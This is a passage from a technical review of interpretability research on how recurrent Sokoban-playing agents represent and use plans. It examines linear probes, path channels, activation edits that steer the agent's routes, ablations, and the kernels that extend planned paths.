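and outputs the label with the highest score. The weights w_k are all that it learns. A probe can only add up weighted activations, so it cannot work out a Sokoban solution itself. If it predicts later moves accurately, the network has probably done most of the work.

In this research, a probe usually labels one square at a time with "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". The F1 score for a label combines two measures. Precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. Suppose "right" is the true label on four squares, and the probe predicts "right" on five squares, three of them correctly. Its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4, and

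F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

Accuracy would be misleading here because "never" is the true label on most squares. If boxes will leave only 6 of the 64 squares, a probe that always predicts "never" is right 91% of the time. Its F1 score is 0.95 for "never" and zero for each direction. Macro F1 averages the scores for all five labels equally, so this probe would get only 0.19.

### What the probes predict

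Sokoban's rules are local, in that what happens to a square depends on the squares next to it. Bush and colleagues therefore guessed that an agent would store its plan square by square, and they defined two labels for each square:

- The box-move label is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. It is "never" if no box will leave the square during the rest of the episode.
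- The agent-move label is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square. It is "never" if the agent will not step onto the square again.

(One sentence in their paper gives the label "left" to a square that the agent enters from the left, but the arrows in its figures follow the direction of movement.)

Taufeeque and colleagues use the same box label, but their agent label records the direction in which the agent will next leave the square. They describe both labels as the same.

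A level with nine free squares in a three-by-three grid shows the difference. Columns run from a to c, left to right, and rows from 1 to 3, top to bottom. The player starts on a2, the box is on b2 and the target is c3. The solution is right, up, right, down. The first move pushes the box to c2. The player then walks through b1 to c1 and pushes the box down onto the target.

| Square | Box move | Agent move, by arrival (Cambridge) | Agent move, by departure (FAR.AI) |
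|---|---|---|---|
| a2 (player) | never | never | right |
| b2 (box) | right | right | up |
| b1 | never | up | right |
| c1 | never | right | down |
| c2 | down | down | never |
| c3 (target) | never | never | never |

The labels change as the agent plays. After the first move, the box-move label on b2 becomes "never", because no box will leave that square again.

Experimenters can fill in these labels only after an episode has ended, because the labels record what this agent went on to do. If the agent is about to ruin a level, the correct label is the push that ruins it. The labels give a direction for each square but not when the move happens, and if two boxes will pass through a square, they record only the first push.

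### Results for the Cambridge agent

Bush and colleagues trained probes on the cell state after the last tick of each step, with separate probes for each of the three layers. A 1×1 probe takes as input the 32 activations at the square it is labelling and has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A 3×3 probe also takes the activations at the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. The training data came from 3,000 episodes on unfiltered training levels, or about 106,600 steps, and the test data from 1,000 episodes on unfiltered validation levels. Baseline probes used the raw observation of the same squares instead.

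Averaging the published scores for the five labels gives these macro F1 values:

| Input | Box moves, 1×1 | Box moves, 3×3 | Agent moves, 1×1 | Agent moves, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Layer 2 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Layer 3 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Raw observation | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The 1×1 baseline's only input is what is on the square. It scored zero for "up", "down" and "left", and about 27% of its "right" predictions were correct, for both box moves and agent moves. It had probably learned to predict "right" for every box not yet on a target. That would explain why the two figures match. The agent can step onto a box's square only by pushing the box off it, so the box-move and agent-move labels agree wherever there is a box.

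Adding the surrounding squares to a probe's input raises the baseline's score by 24 to 27 points but the other probes' scores by only 1 to 8 points. Bush and colleagues found the same pattern with 5×5 and 7×7 patches. They conclude that the network stores each square's label at the matching position in its state.

This conclusion is right for most of the information, but the gain from the 3×3 patch is larger than it looks. In layers 1 and 3, the patch closes about half of the box probe's remaining gap to a perfect score, so neighbouring positions do hold some useful information. The result also concerns only where the network stores its predictions. By the last tick, the activations at one square can depend on the whole board.

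The baseline is a fairly weak control because it is linear and takes only a patch of the board as input, so it cannot detect even a simple combination such as a box with a wall behind it. Probing an untrained DRC would better test how much of the probe's score comes from the architecture alone. Bush and colleagues found that probe scores rose over the first 50 million training steps, which suggests that training matters. However, the scores may also have risen because the agent's moves became easier to predict as it learned to play consistently.

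The team tried several other labels:

- **Visits without directions.** Probes that predicted only whether the agent would enter a square, or push a box off it, did slightly better than the original ones. The network therefore represents the direction of most moves as well as their location.
- **Reversed directions.** With 1×1 probes, the agent's direction of departure was moderately harder to predict than its direction of arrival. The direction in which a box would arrive was slightly harder to predict than the direction in which it would leave.
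- **Numbered actions.** Probes that read a layer's entire cell state tried to predict the agent's action 1, 2 and so on up to 10 steps ahead. They beat the baseline only modestly.

Bush and colleagues conclude from the last result that the agent does not plan by storing a numbered list of actions. The probe results are evidence against a list that is stored linearly. But linear probes would also do poorly at recovering the order of moves from a map of directions, because that requires finding the agent's square and then looking up the direction there, which a linear probe cannot do.

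A high score for single squares does not guarantee that the whole plan is correct. If a route takes ten pushes and the probe finds each with an independent probability of 0.92, it will find all ten only 43% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however. In the boards that Bush and colleagues display, the predicted arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing.

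### Results for the FAR.AI agent

Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI trained their probes on harder levels, from the hard Boxoban set, and gave them more of the network's state. Each probe received the hidden state and cell state at one square from all three layers, 192 numbers in total. The team left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming, so the scores describe plans that have had some time to develop.

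The F1 score was 86.4% for box moves and 72.3% for agent moves. Two other probes predicted which box the agent would push next (F1 score 74.2%) and which target it would fill next (54.3%). The network's state therefore contains some information about the order of the agent's tasks, as well as the routes.

The team computed these F1 scores by treating each pairing of a square with a label as a separate yes-or-no question and pooling the answers, rather than averaging a score for each label (macro F1). If the pool included all five labels, F1 would equal accuracy, and always predicting that no box will leave would probably score above 86.4%. The published scores therefore probably cover only the four directions.

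The closest equivalent for the Cambridge agent is its second-layer average over the four directions, which is 0.92 for box moves and 0.82 for agent moves. The FAR.AI agent's lower scores are not good evidence that it has a worse plan. The FAR.AI agent fails more than half of the hard levels and tends to walk in circles once a level is lost, which probably makes its own moves difficult to predict. Labelling departures may also have lowered its agent-move score, as it did for the Cambridge agent.

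The FAR.AI box-move probe also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This figure appears to be recall, so it would not count predicted pushes that never took place. Some distant pushes are easy to predict, such as those that take a box along a corridor with only one way out. Even so, the result shows that the network's state contains information about much more than the next few moves.

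### Path channels

A probe combines many activations, so a good score does not show how the network arranges the information. The first sign that the FAR.AI agent arranges it simply came from a comparison with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a larger learned set. Taufeeque and colleagues found that each autoencoder feature they could interpret was already present in a single channel. Individual channels predicted the next action about as well as linear probes did, and the channels' F1 scores were on average 5.9 points higher than those of the autoencoder features.

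In their later study, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the agent's hidden state, 32 in each layer. They classed 59 as path channels:

- 20 box-movement channels, each for one direction. They are active at squares from which the agent will push a box that way.
- 10 agent-movement channels, which do the same for the agent's own moves.
- 29 combined channels, which mix two or more directions of box or agent movement.

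Of the other 37 channels, eight represent the agent's next action and eight mainly mark targets, though some of these also mark boxes or the agent. The team could not interpret the remaining 21, and some labels in the catalogue are tentative. The 29 combined channels do not give a single direction for each square, so the description "one channel for one direction" fits 30 of the 59.

Channel 17 of the middle layer, for example, becomes strongly negative at squares from which the agent will soon push a box down. Other channels use positive values, and many are offset from the board by about a square, possibly because the FAR.AI encoder uses 4×4 filters, which have no central square. The team estimated each channel's offset and corrected for it before comparing activations with moves.

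Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels and one of the 10 agent-movement channels are long-term.

Having both short-term and long-term channels lets the network store two moves for the same square. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. Before the first push, the short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel can both be active there. After the first push, the short-term "down" channel also becomes active. The team found this pattern on average for every direction except up. A box-move probe cannot detect the second push until the first has happened, because its label holds only one direction.

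### Predictions from single channels

Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well single channels predict moves using AUC, the probability that a channel ranks a randomly chosen square where the move will happen above one where it will not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Short-term channels scored highly for moves up to 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels scored highly for later moves, up to the end of the episode. The next-action channels scored close to 1, but only for the next move.

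The team also tested whether the channels only reflect what is visible on the board. They used linear regression to predict each channel's activations, first from visible features alone and then with the agent's future moves added. The visible features were the agent, floor, empty targets, and boxes on and off targets. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual activations.

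| Channel group | Number of channels | Visible features only | With future moves added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Agent movement and next action | 18 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Combined paths | 29 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Targets, boxes and agent | 8 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| No label | 21 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Future moves add a lot to the predictions for path channels and little for the channels that mark objects, as the catalogue implies. (The paper's text puts the correlation with visible features below 20% for every channel, which its own averages contradict.)

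### Four more networks

A catalogue made by hand for one network might not apply to others, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) agents from different random starting points and labelled their channels automatically. They gave a channel a label if its AUC for the corresponding moves exceeded 0.95 after a search over possible shifts and both signs.

Each of the four networks had 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels. Each had 2 to 5 long-term channels and at least 26 short-term ones. Each also had 3 or 4 channels of each of the two next-action types.

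The exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern. A channel can get a high AUC partly by giving low ranks to walls and other squares that no box will leave. When the team applied the method to the original network, it matched the hand-made labels for box and agent channels with an F1 score of only 73.7%. It found 31 box-movement channels, compared with the 20 the team had found by hand, perhaps because it included some of the combined channels.

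The replication is still good evidence that this architecture, trained in this way, tends to develop separate channels for future moves, though it covers only networks the FAR.AI team trained. The Cambridge agent's probe results suggest a similar arrangement, but a probe could be just as accurate if the information were spread across all 32 channels at a square.

### From decodable to used

The probes and channels show that the agents' activations contain information about their future moves, but they do not establish that the agents use that information to choose their moves. Taufeeque and colleagues also make this point, and say that researchers have to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes to match.

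A probe could succeed without finding a plan that guides play. One way is to rely on correlates, activations that tend to accompany a move without helping to cause it. For example, a channel might mark squares from which a box can still reach a target. Most future pushes would start from such squares, so the channel would help a probe even if the agent had not yet chosen a route.

The network might also predict its own moves for some purpose other than choosing them. For example, even if the actor didn't use a forecast of the route, the forecast would help the critic estimate the remaining reward, which depends on how many steps the agent will take.

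Training a probe does not distinguish channels that influence the agent's moves from channels that only correlate with them. Suppose two channels signal the same future move with equal, independent noise, but only one influences the agent. The best linear probe weights both equally, because averaging them halves the variance of the noise. A more accurate probe can therefore be a worse guide to which channels the network uses.

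The regression results suggest that the FAR.AI agent has this problem. Adding future moves raised the average correlation for the 21 unlabelled channels by 0.25, the same increase as for the combined path channels. Information about future moves is therefore spread well beyond the channels that the team thinks hold the plan, and a probe that reads all 96 channels can use it.

Taufeeque and colleagues later concluded that the earlier probes gave weight both to path channels and to channels that were only spuriously correlated with the moves. They use this to explain why editing path channels changes the agent's behaviour more reliably than editing activations along the directions the probes learned.

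The explanation is plausible, but it fits the agent-move probe better than the box-move probe. Editing with the box-move probe worked almost as well as editing the box-movement channels, but the gap was large for agent moves. The shifts between channels and the board may also have contributed, because a probe that reads every channel at the same square reads some of them out of place and may have to rely on correlates to compensate. Retraining the probes on path channels alone, with the shifts corrected, would help distinguish the two explanations.

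## Editing the represented plan and watching the agent's moves

To find out whether an agent uses its represented plan, experimenters can change the plan during play and check whether the agent's moves change to match. Taufeeque and colleagues build this test into their definition of a "causally represented" plan. Let *z* stand for the network's current state, s_k for the position at a later step *k*, and a_k for the action the agent takes there. A plan is causally represented if some simple model *m*, such as a linear probe, meets two conditions:

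1. Prediction: m(z, s_k) gives a_k with sufficient accuracy, averaged over later steps.
2. Causality: after experimenters change *z* to z′, the agent's later actions match m(z′, s_k).

The later position appears in both conditions because the plan is a map of directions, which gives an action only for a known square.

A successful edit changes both the decoded plan and the behaviour that follows. A change in the decoded plan at the edited square proves little, because adding the probe's vector *w* for a label raises that label's score by w · w, which is positive whatever the network does next. Behaviour is a harder test. Changes in the decoded plan at squares the experimenters did not edit are also informative, because only the network's own computation can produce them.

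### Steering the Cambridge agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues edited the Cambridge agent's cell state with the vectors that their 1×1 probes had learned. If *g* is the list of 32 cell-state values at a square and *w* is the vector for a label, the edit is

g′ = g + w

Adding the "up" vector pushes the network towards representing an upward move at that square, and adding the "never" vector towards representing no move there.

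The team tried this on levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. In Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either route. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. The team designed 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected each design to make eight versions, giving 200 levels per type. The extra versions are less informative than new designs would be, but they do test whether the edits work in every direction.

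In each edit, the experimenters added the "never" vector along the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route, which was its first square in Agent-Shortcut levels and the box's starting square in Box-Shortcut levels. They stopped adding it once the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

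As a control, the team made the same edits with random vectors of similar length. The table gives the average success rate and standard deviation across five trained or five random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (±0.5) | 33.7% (±32.7) | 56.2% (±1.4) | 31.5% (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (±1.9) | 29.8% (±36.8) | 72.7% (±1.1) | 30.9% (±25.8) |
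| 3 | 98.8% (±0.0) | 27.8% (±37.9) | 80.6% (±2.4) | 4.1% (±5.4) |

The trained vectors did better in every comparison. The agent also had to finish the long route after the direction vector had stopped, and then solve the rest of the level. An edit that triggered only one move would not make it do this.

The random vectors succeeded more often than one might expect, and their results varied widely. For Agent-Shortcut edits in the third layer, they averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one of the five vectors succeeded on roughly 70% of levels. Apparently, a strong enough disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it, whatever the vector represents. Box-Shortcut edits in the third layer are the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

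The decoded plans changed too. In the team's examples, four steps into an edited level, the probe's arrows follow the long route across unedited squares. These are individual boards, so the evidence that edits change the rest of the plan is less systematic than the evidence that they change behaviour.

### The strength and placement of the edits

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues tested the vectors at different strengths and added direction vectors to between zero and three squares of the long route. The success rate fell when the edits were too weak or too strong. Weak edits hardly change what the network represents, and the team suggests that strong ones push its activations outside their normal range. Editing more squares raised the success rate at low strengths and lowered it at high ones, which fits this explanation.

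The team also left out the "never" vectors along the short route. Success fell in both types of level, but much more in Agent-Shortcut levels, so the high scores there depend heavily on marking the short route as unused. Once that route is marked, the agent may find the other one in its usual way, as it would if a wall blocked the short one. The Agent-Shortcut results still suggest that the "never" representation affects the agent's choice of route, but they are weaker evidence that the agent follows directions written into its state. The Box-Shortcut results are better evidence for that, because more of the effect remains with only the direction vectors.

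How well a probe performs at a layer does not reliably predict how well edits work there. In the Cambridge agent, box-move probes did equally well in the first and third layers, but the success rate of Box-Shortcut edits was 24 percentage points higher in the third.

The group's other networks show similar mismatches. In the DRC(9,1), Box-Shortcut edits worked much better in the sixth layer than in the eighth, where the probes were slightly more accurate. In a 24-block ResNet the team also trained, both kinds of edit worked very well at the first block, even though probes were more accurate at later blocks. This may be because an early edit leaves more layers to compute its consequences. Edits in both networks required vectors four times as long as those the probes had learned. Edits also worked in the DRC(1,9), more reliably for agent routes than for box routes.

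Bush and colleagues used similar edits to make the Cambridge agent solve levels that it otherwise fails without thinking steps.

### The FAR.AI edit

Taufeeque and colleagues wanted an edit that would work at any step of an ordinary hard level. Let *h* be the activations that a probe reads at a square, and let *p* be its vector for the desired direction. They make the smallest change to *h* that brings the score h · p up to a chosen value α:

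h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here ‖p‖² means p · p. The smallest change is along *p*, because moving at right angles to *p* leaves the score unchanged. Moving by *t* times *p* raises the score by t‖p‖², so *t* must be the shortfall from α divided by ‖p‖². If the score is already at least α, the formula changes nothing.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the vector for "up" is (1, 2), so that ‖p‖² = 5, and α is 10.

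| Starting activations | "Up" score before | After Bush's edit | After the FAR.AI formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, −2) | −8 | (−3, 0), score −3 | (−0.4, 5.2), score 10 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | (3, 1), score 5 | (4, 3), score 10 |
| (4, 4) | 12 | (5, 6), score 17 | (4, 4), score 12 |

Bush's edit always adds 5 to the score, whereas the FAR.AI formula adds only enough to make up the shortfall. Bush's fixed addition leaves the first square's score negative and raises the third square's score, which was already high. Its effect may also build up during an episode, because Bush and colleagues repeat the addition at every step and the cell state carries over.

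Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other labels to zero. Suppose the vector for "left" is (2, −1). The second square in the table then starts with a score of 5 for "left" and 0 for "up". After Bush's edit, the two directions tie at 5. The FAR.AI formula raises "up" to 10 but leaves "left" at 5. Subtracting (2, −1) from (4, 3) then gives (2, 4), which lowers "left" to 0 and keeps "up" at 10. The FAR.AI team reports that it needed this more precise method to see effects on hard levels.

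### Average and best-case effects

The FAR.AI team edited the agent's state at individual steps of hard levels and checked whether the relevant move changed as intended. The team searched for the value of α that worked best for each probe. Setting α too high could make the agent act randomly.

The average effect is the share of the 24,000 attempted edits that succeeded. For the best-case effect, the experimenters try all three alternatives to the original direction in each of 8,000 cases and count a success if any of them works without causing an obvious deadlock, meaning a position in which a box can no longer reach a target.

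The best-case measure is more lenient because it ignores failures if another direction works. To show how much this matters, the last column gives the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts, each with the average success rate.

| Probe | α | Average effect | Best-case effect | Expected from three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box moves | 30 | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
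| Agent moves | 10 | 7.1% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| Next box | 40 | 5.5% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Next target | 30 | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The best-case scores are close to what three independent attempts would give. For box moves, 49.3% better estimates how often a particular edit has its intended effect. The best-case score of 82.5% is the chance that the experimenters can redirect the box in at least one way.

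The team introduced the best-case measure because many of the failed edits would have led to deadlock if the agent had followed them. The concern is reasonable, since the average counts it as a failure when the agent avoids a push that would cause deadlock. Walls would also make some of the requested pushes impossible. But the best-case score cannot show how many failures have these causes. A better measure would average over every direction except those where the push is impossible or would cause deadlock.

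The team reports these scores without a random-vector control, but the other probes provide a rough comparison. The same procedure has little effect with the vectors for the next box or target, so the large effect of the box-move edits is unlikely to come from disturbance alone.

### Edits to single channels

In their later study of the same agent, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the path channels directly. They collected 10,000 transitions and measured how often an edit made the agent take any alternative action. This resembles the best-case measure, so the table includes the best-case probe scores for comparison.

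| What the experimenters edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-move probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-move probe | 20.7% |

The box-movement channels scored 3.8 points higher than the box-move probe, a difference within the combined margins of error. The probe scores also come from hard levels, whereas the later study mostly used medium ones. The agent-movement channels scored more than 32 points higher than the agent-move probe, although the difference in levels may have contributed.

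Taufeeque and colleagues explain the lower score for agent-movement channels by noting that these channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box. Their test included pushes. Scoring steps with and without pushes separately would show whether this explains the remaining failures.

The next-action channels have the highest scores but reveal the least about planning, because they belong to the last stage between the plan and the move. The grid channels pick out the next action at the agent's square, the pooled channels spread that result across the board, and the final layers use the pooled channels to select a move. Any network must have activations near its output that determine its next action, whether it has planned 30 moves ahead or is reacting to the current board. Editing those activations shows how the agent carries out a decision, but not how it reached one.

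An edit to a planned push in the box-movement channels has to pass through several stages before it changes a move. This is because the agent-movement channels copy the planned pushes, shift them to where the agent must stand, and add the walks between boxes.

### Removing information carried between steps

Adding something to the network's state can show that a representation is able to influence behaviour. Removing the representation, which is called ablation, can show whether the agent normally depends on it.

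Taufeeque and colleagues set the previous value of selected channels to zero and recomputed those channels' activations from the observation and the remaining channels. The selected channels could still respond to the board but could not carry information from earlier steps. The team chose this method because it keeps activations closer to those that occurred in training than switching the channels off would.

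| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The other 37 channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

Removing memory from 59 channels could do more harm than removing it from 37 because there are more of them, so the third row allows a comparison between equal numbers of channels. Removing memory from the path channels still reduced the solve rate about four times as much. These drops appear to be relative to the original solve rate. If that rate was the agent's usual 76.6% on medium levels, the agent still solved about 32% of levels without memory in its path channels.

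The result shows that the agent needs information it has stored in these channels. That information could be a plan, but it could also be something else useful, such as a map of dangerous squares. The result supports planning when combined with the evidence that the same channels predict future moves and that editing them redirects boxes. The 32% is not surprising, because the agent can rebuild part of a plan from the board at each step, and some levels may need little planning.

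Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced the FAR.AI agent's cell state with its average at the first tick of every step, in all three layers, and performance fell by only 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the agent could not solve any levels. The FAR.AI agent therefore carries most of its useful information from step to step in the hidden state. This raises a question about Bush and colleagues' results, because they steered the Cambridge agent by editing its cell state.

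Several explanations could reconcile these results. Nobody has run the same ablation on the Cambridge agent, so it may rely more on its cell state. The cell state also feeds into the hidden state, so editing the cell state can change the hidden state too. And a state that normally contributes little may still have a large effect when an edit changes it by a large amount. In that case, the edits would show that cell states can influence the route, but not that the agent normally stores its route there. Averaging out the Cambridge agent's cell state, then repeating the shortcut edits on its hidden state, would help decide between these explanations.

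### Why the agent-move results differ

Agent-move edits worked on up to 98.8% of Agent-Shortcut levels in the Cambridge agent, but their average effect in the FAR.AI agent was only 7.1%. Differences between the tests probably explain most of this apparent disagreement about whether DRCs use plans for their own movements.

Agent-Shortcut levels let the agent choose between two routes that both lead to a solution. At an arbitrary step of a hard level, the agent is often about to push a box or walking to a particular side of one, so a different move may be pointless or harmful. The planned pushes also determine many of the agent's moves, so when an edit changes only the agent's planned direction, the unchanged box plan still influences where it goes.

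The FAR.AI team's own test levels support this explanation. On the level with two equally good routes, where the unedited agent wavered, an agent-move edit on the first step was enough to make the agent follow whichever route the experimenters chose. Agent-move edits can therefore work well or badly on the same network, depending on the level. The team concludes that the agent prioritizes box directions and uses agent directions as secondary guidance.

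The edits and measures also differ. Bush and colleagues marked the whole short route as "never" at every step, which made a large difference in these levels. The FAR.AI team edited only the agent's current square and left the rest of its planned path in place. Its agent-move labels record the agent leaving a square, while Bush and colleagues' labels record it entering one. Bush and colleagues counted whole levels completed by the long route, while the FAR.AI team counted individual moves.

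Some of the difference may still come from the networks. The 53.2% score for agent-movement channels shows that the FAR.AI agent uses information about its own future moves and that the probe's vector was a poor way to edit that information. Running Agent-Shortcut levels on the FAR.AI agent, or single-step edits on the Cambridge agent during hard levels, would show how much of the difference remains.

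### Edits that fail or do not last

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that box-move edits seemed to work only when they did not lead to an obvious deadlock. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if the box later had to move away from that wall to reach the target.

Edits could also stop affecting the agent once they ended. On a nearly empty level, the team edited the box's direction for the first four steps, and the agent followed the edited route. The edits then stopped, and on the fifth step the agent switched to a shorter route. In most cases where the edited plan was worse than the agent's own, the agent found a better plan once the editing stopped. When two routes were equally good, however, an edit could commit the agent to one of them.

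These failures count against the idea that a probe vector acts as a direct command to move, because a command should work just as well when the push is disastrous. Other parts of the network's computation seem able to override the edit, and they are sensitive to the position of walls and targets. The network may keep rebuilding its plan from the board and correcting bad changes. A simpler possibility is that it has a separate rule against certain pushes.

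Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network may instead have malfunctioned because the edits left it with contradictory plans. They edited only the square that the box, target or agent currently occupied, so the activations at other squares still contained the old plan. If this explanation is right, editing every square along the new route should make the edits more reliable, even when that route leads to deadlock. If the network is detecting bad consequences, it should still reject routes that lead to deadlock. The Cambridge team found that editing extra squares helps when the edits are weak, but this does not distinguish between the explanations because both routes in its levels lead to a solution.

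Decoding the plan just after a failed edit would also help. If the arrow has returned to its original direction before the agent moves, the edit did not last and the agent is still following its represented plan. If the arrow still shows the edited direction but the agent does something else, the second condition in the definition of a causally represented plan has failed.

### Edits outside the network's normal range

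Even when an edit produces the expected move, it may do so in a way the network never uses in normal play. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common editing methods often produce activations unlike those that arise naturally.

Combining natural values can be enough to cause this. Suppose the normal activations of two channels lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Similarly, an experimenter might set a "right" channel to a value it often takes while a "down" channel remains strongly active at the same square, a combination the network may rarely produce. The FAR.AI team reduces this risk in its probe edits by setting competing labels to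 zero.

An unusual activation does not always matter. If an edit adds *v* to the activation *h*, and Wv = 0 for the next set of weights *W*, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the next layer's input is the same as before. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. They call a case pernicious when the edit activates a hidden pathway that plays no part in normal behaviour. They stress that the harm depends on the claim. A hidden pathway is no objection to claiming only that experimenters can steer the agent with a certain vector, but it is a serious objection to claiming that the agent normally chooses its route in the same way.

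Checking whether edited activations look normal may not reveal that an edit succeeded for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to edits, so the researchers knew which edits had succeeded for the wrong reason. They tried to identify these edits by measuring how far the edited activations were from normal ones. On a task about gendered pronouns, two such distance measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than chance, because the misleading edits tended to look more normal than the others.

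Liu and Chen had more success with a test on units later in the network. They forced these units to stay within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same output, then checked how much of the edit's effect disappeared. The test identified misleading successes with AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual units outside their normal range. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. This second case is relevant to the cell-state edits because the tanh function and output gate limit each hidden value, however large the edit is.

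In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, without added pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed this kind of dependence on abnormal activity in individual units. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. The results therefore do not show that most successful edits are misleading. They also come from language models, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in a DRC.

A simpler safeguard is to make a similar edit where it should have no effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for edits at one position in a language model's text. Edits at the next position moved the activations about as far from normal but changed the model's stated confidence very differently, so general disruption was a poor explanation for the effect of the original edits. Bush and colleagues' random vectors serve a similar purpose, but a closer equivalent in Sokoban would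 be to add the trained "never" vectors to squares away from both routes, or a trained vector for the wrong direction.

Liu and Chen's later-stage test is also fairly easy to adapt to Sokoban. Experimenters could put a wall across the short route and record the network's activations as the agent takes the long route with its plan unedited. They could then remove the wall, edit the plan, and keep later activations within the recorded ranges. If the agent still took the long route, its response to the edit would be less likely to depend on a pathway it never uses in normal play.

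## How the network's weights build and revise a plan

Editing the path channels changes the FAR.AI agent's moves, but it does not explain how a plan gets into those channels. Bush and colleagues applied their probes to the Cambridge agent at successive ticks and steps, and saw its plans form. The agent extended several paths at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one. In *Interpreting learned search*, an early version of their study of the FAR.AI agent's weights, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for kernels that could produce this behaviour. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolution applies around every square.

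An example with one box shows most of the process. In a straight corridor of eight squares, labelled a to h from left to right, the player starts on a, the box is on b and the target is on h. The player solves the level by pushing the box right six times, once from each square from b to g. A complete plan for the box is therefore activity at those six squares in a channel for rightward pushes.

### Where paths begin

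The encoder produces the first pieces of a path. It has two convolutional layers with 4×4 kernels and no nonlinear function, so the team could merge its weights with the 3×3 kernels of a gate. This gives a single 9×9 kernel that maps the coloured pixels directly to the gate and can respond to objects a few squares away.

In the first layer's box-movement channels, these merged kernels respond to a box or the player by marking squares in the channel's direction, and to a target by marking squares in the opposite direction. In the corridor, a rightward channel would start with activity at b because of the box and at g because of the target. One of the agent's rightward channels responds only to the box and the player, so it starts no path at targets.

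A merged kernel only adds up contributions from separate pixels, so it cannot detect whether a wall stands between a box and the square the kernel marks. The first marks are therefore rough, and later computation has to extend or remove them.

### A simpler form of the update

The later computation happens in the ConvLSTM layers. Each gate, and the candidate content *u*, starts from a sum of three convolutions plus a constant:

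A ∗ e + B ∗ h_below + C ∗ h + b

Here ∗ means convolution, *e* is the encoded board, h_below is the hidden state of the layer below and *h* is the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick. The network then squeezes the sum into a fixed range, which includes negative values for *u* and this agent's output gate.

When the team replaced the forget gate with its average, performance fell by only 2.7%, less than the 21% fall for the cell state. Averaging the input gate, the output gate or *u* left the agent unable to solve any level. The old cell state's contribution, f ⊙ c, can therefore be treated as a constant μ, which gives

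h′ ≈ o ⊙ tanh(μ + i ⊙ u)

This approximation still has memory, because the previous hidden state enters *o*, *i* and *u* through the kernels. It also fits an older result from Guez and colleagues, who tried simpler recurrent modules in place of the ConvLSTM. A gated convolutional network with half the parameters performed almost as well as the original, while one without gates was unstable.

The approximation multiplies its parts, so a signal can enter a channel in several ways. If the input gate is near zero and μ is small, almost nothing in *u* gets through. If *o* and *u* are both negative, their product is positive, so a plan stored as negative values in one channel can become positive in another.

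### Extending, turning and stopping

Some of the kernels that connect path channels to one another lengthen paths. Taufeeque and colleagues call the most important of these linear plan extension kernels. A forward kernel activates the next square in the channel's direction, and a backward kernel activates the previous one.

For the corridor, a toy kernel can combine both jobs. It has a weight of 1 in each position of its middle row and 0 everywhere else. Each application replaces a square's value with

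left neighbour + own value + right neighbour − stop signal

and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The stop signal is 1 on the player's square a and the target square h, and 0 elsewhere.

| Applications | a (player) | b (box) | c | d | e | f | g | h (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

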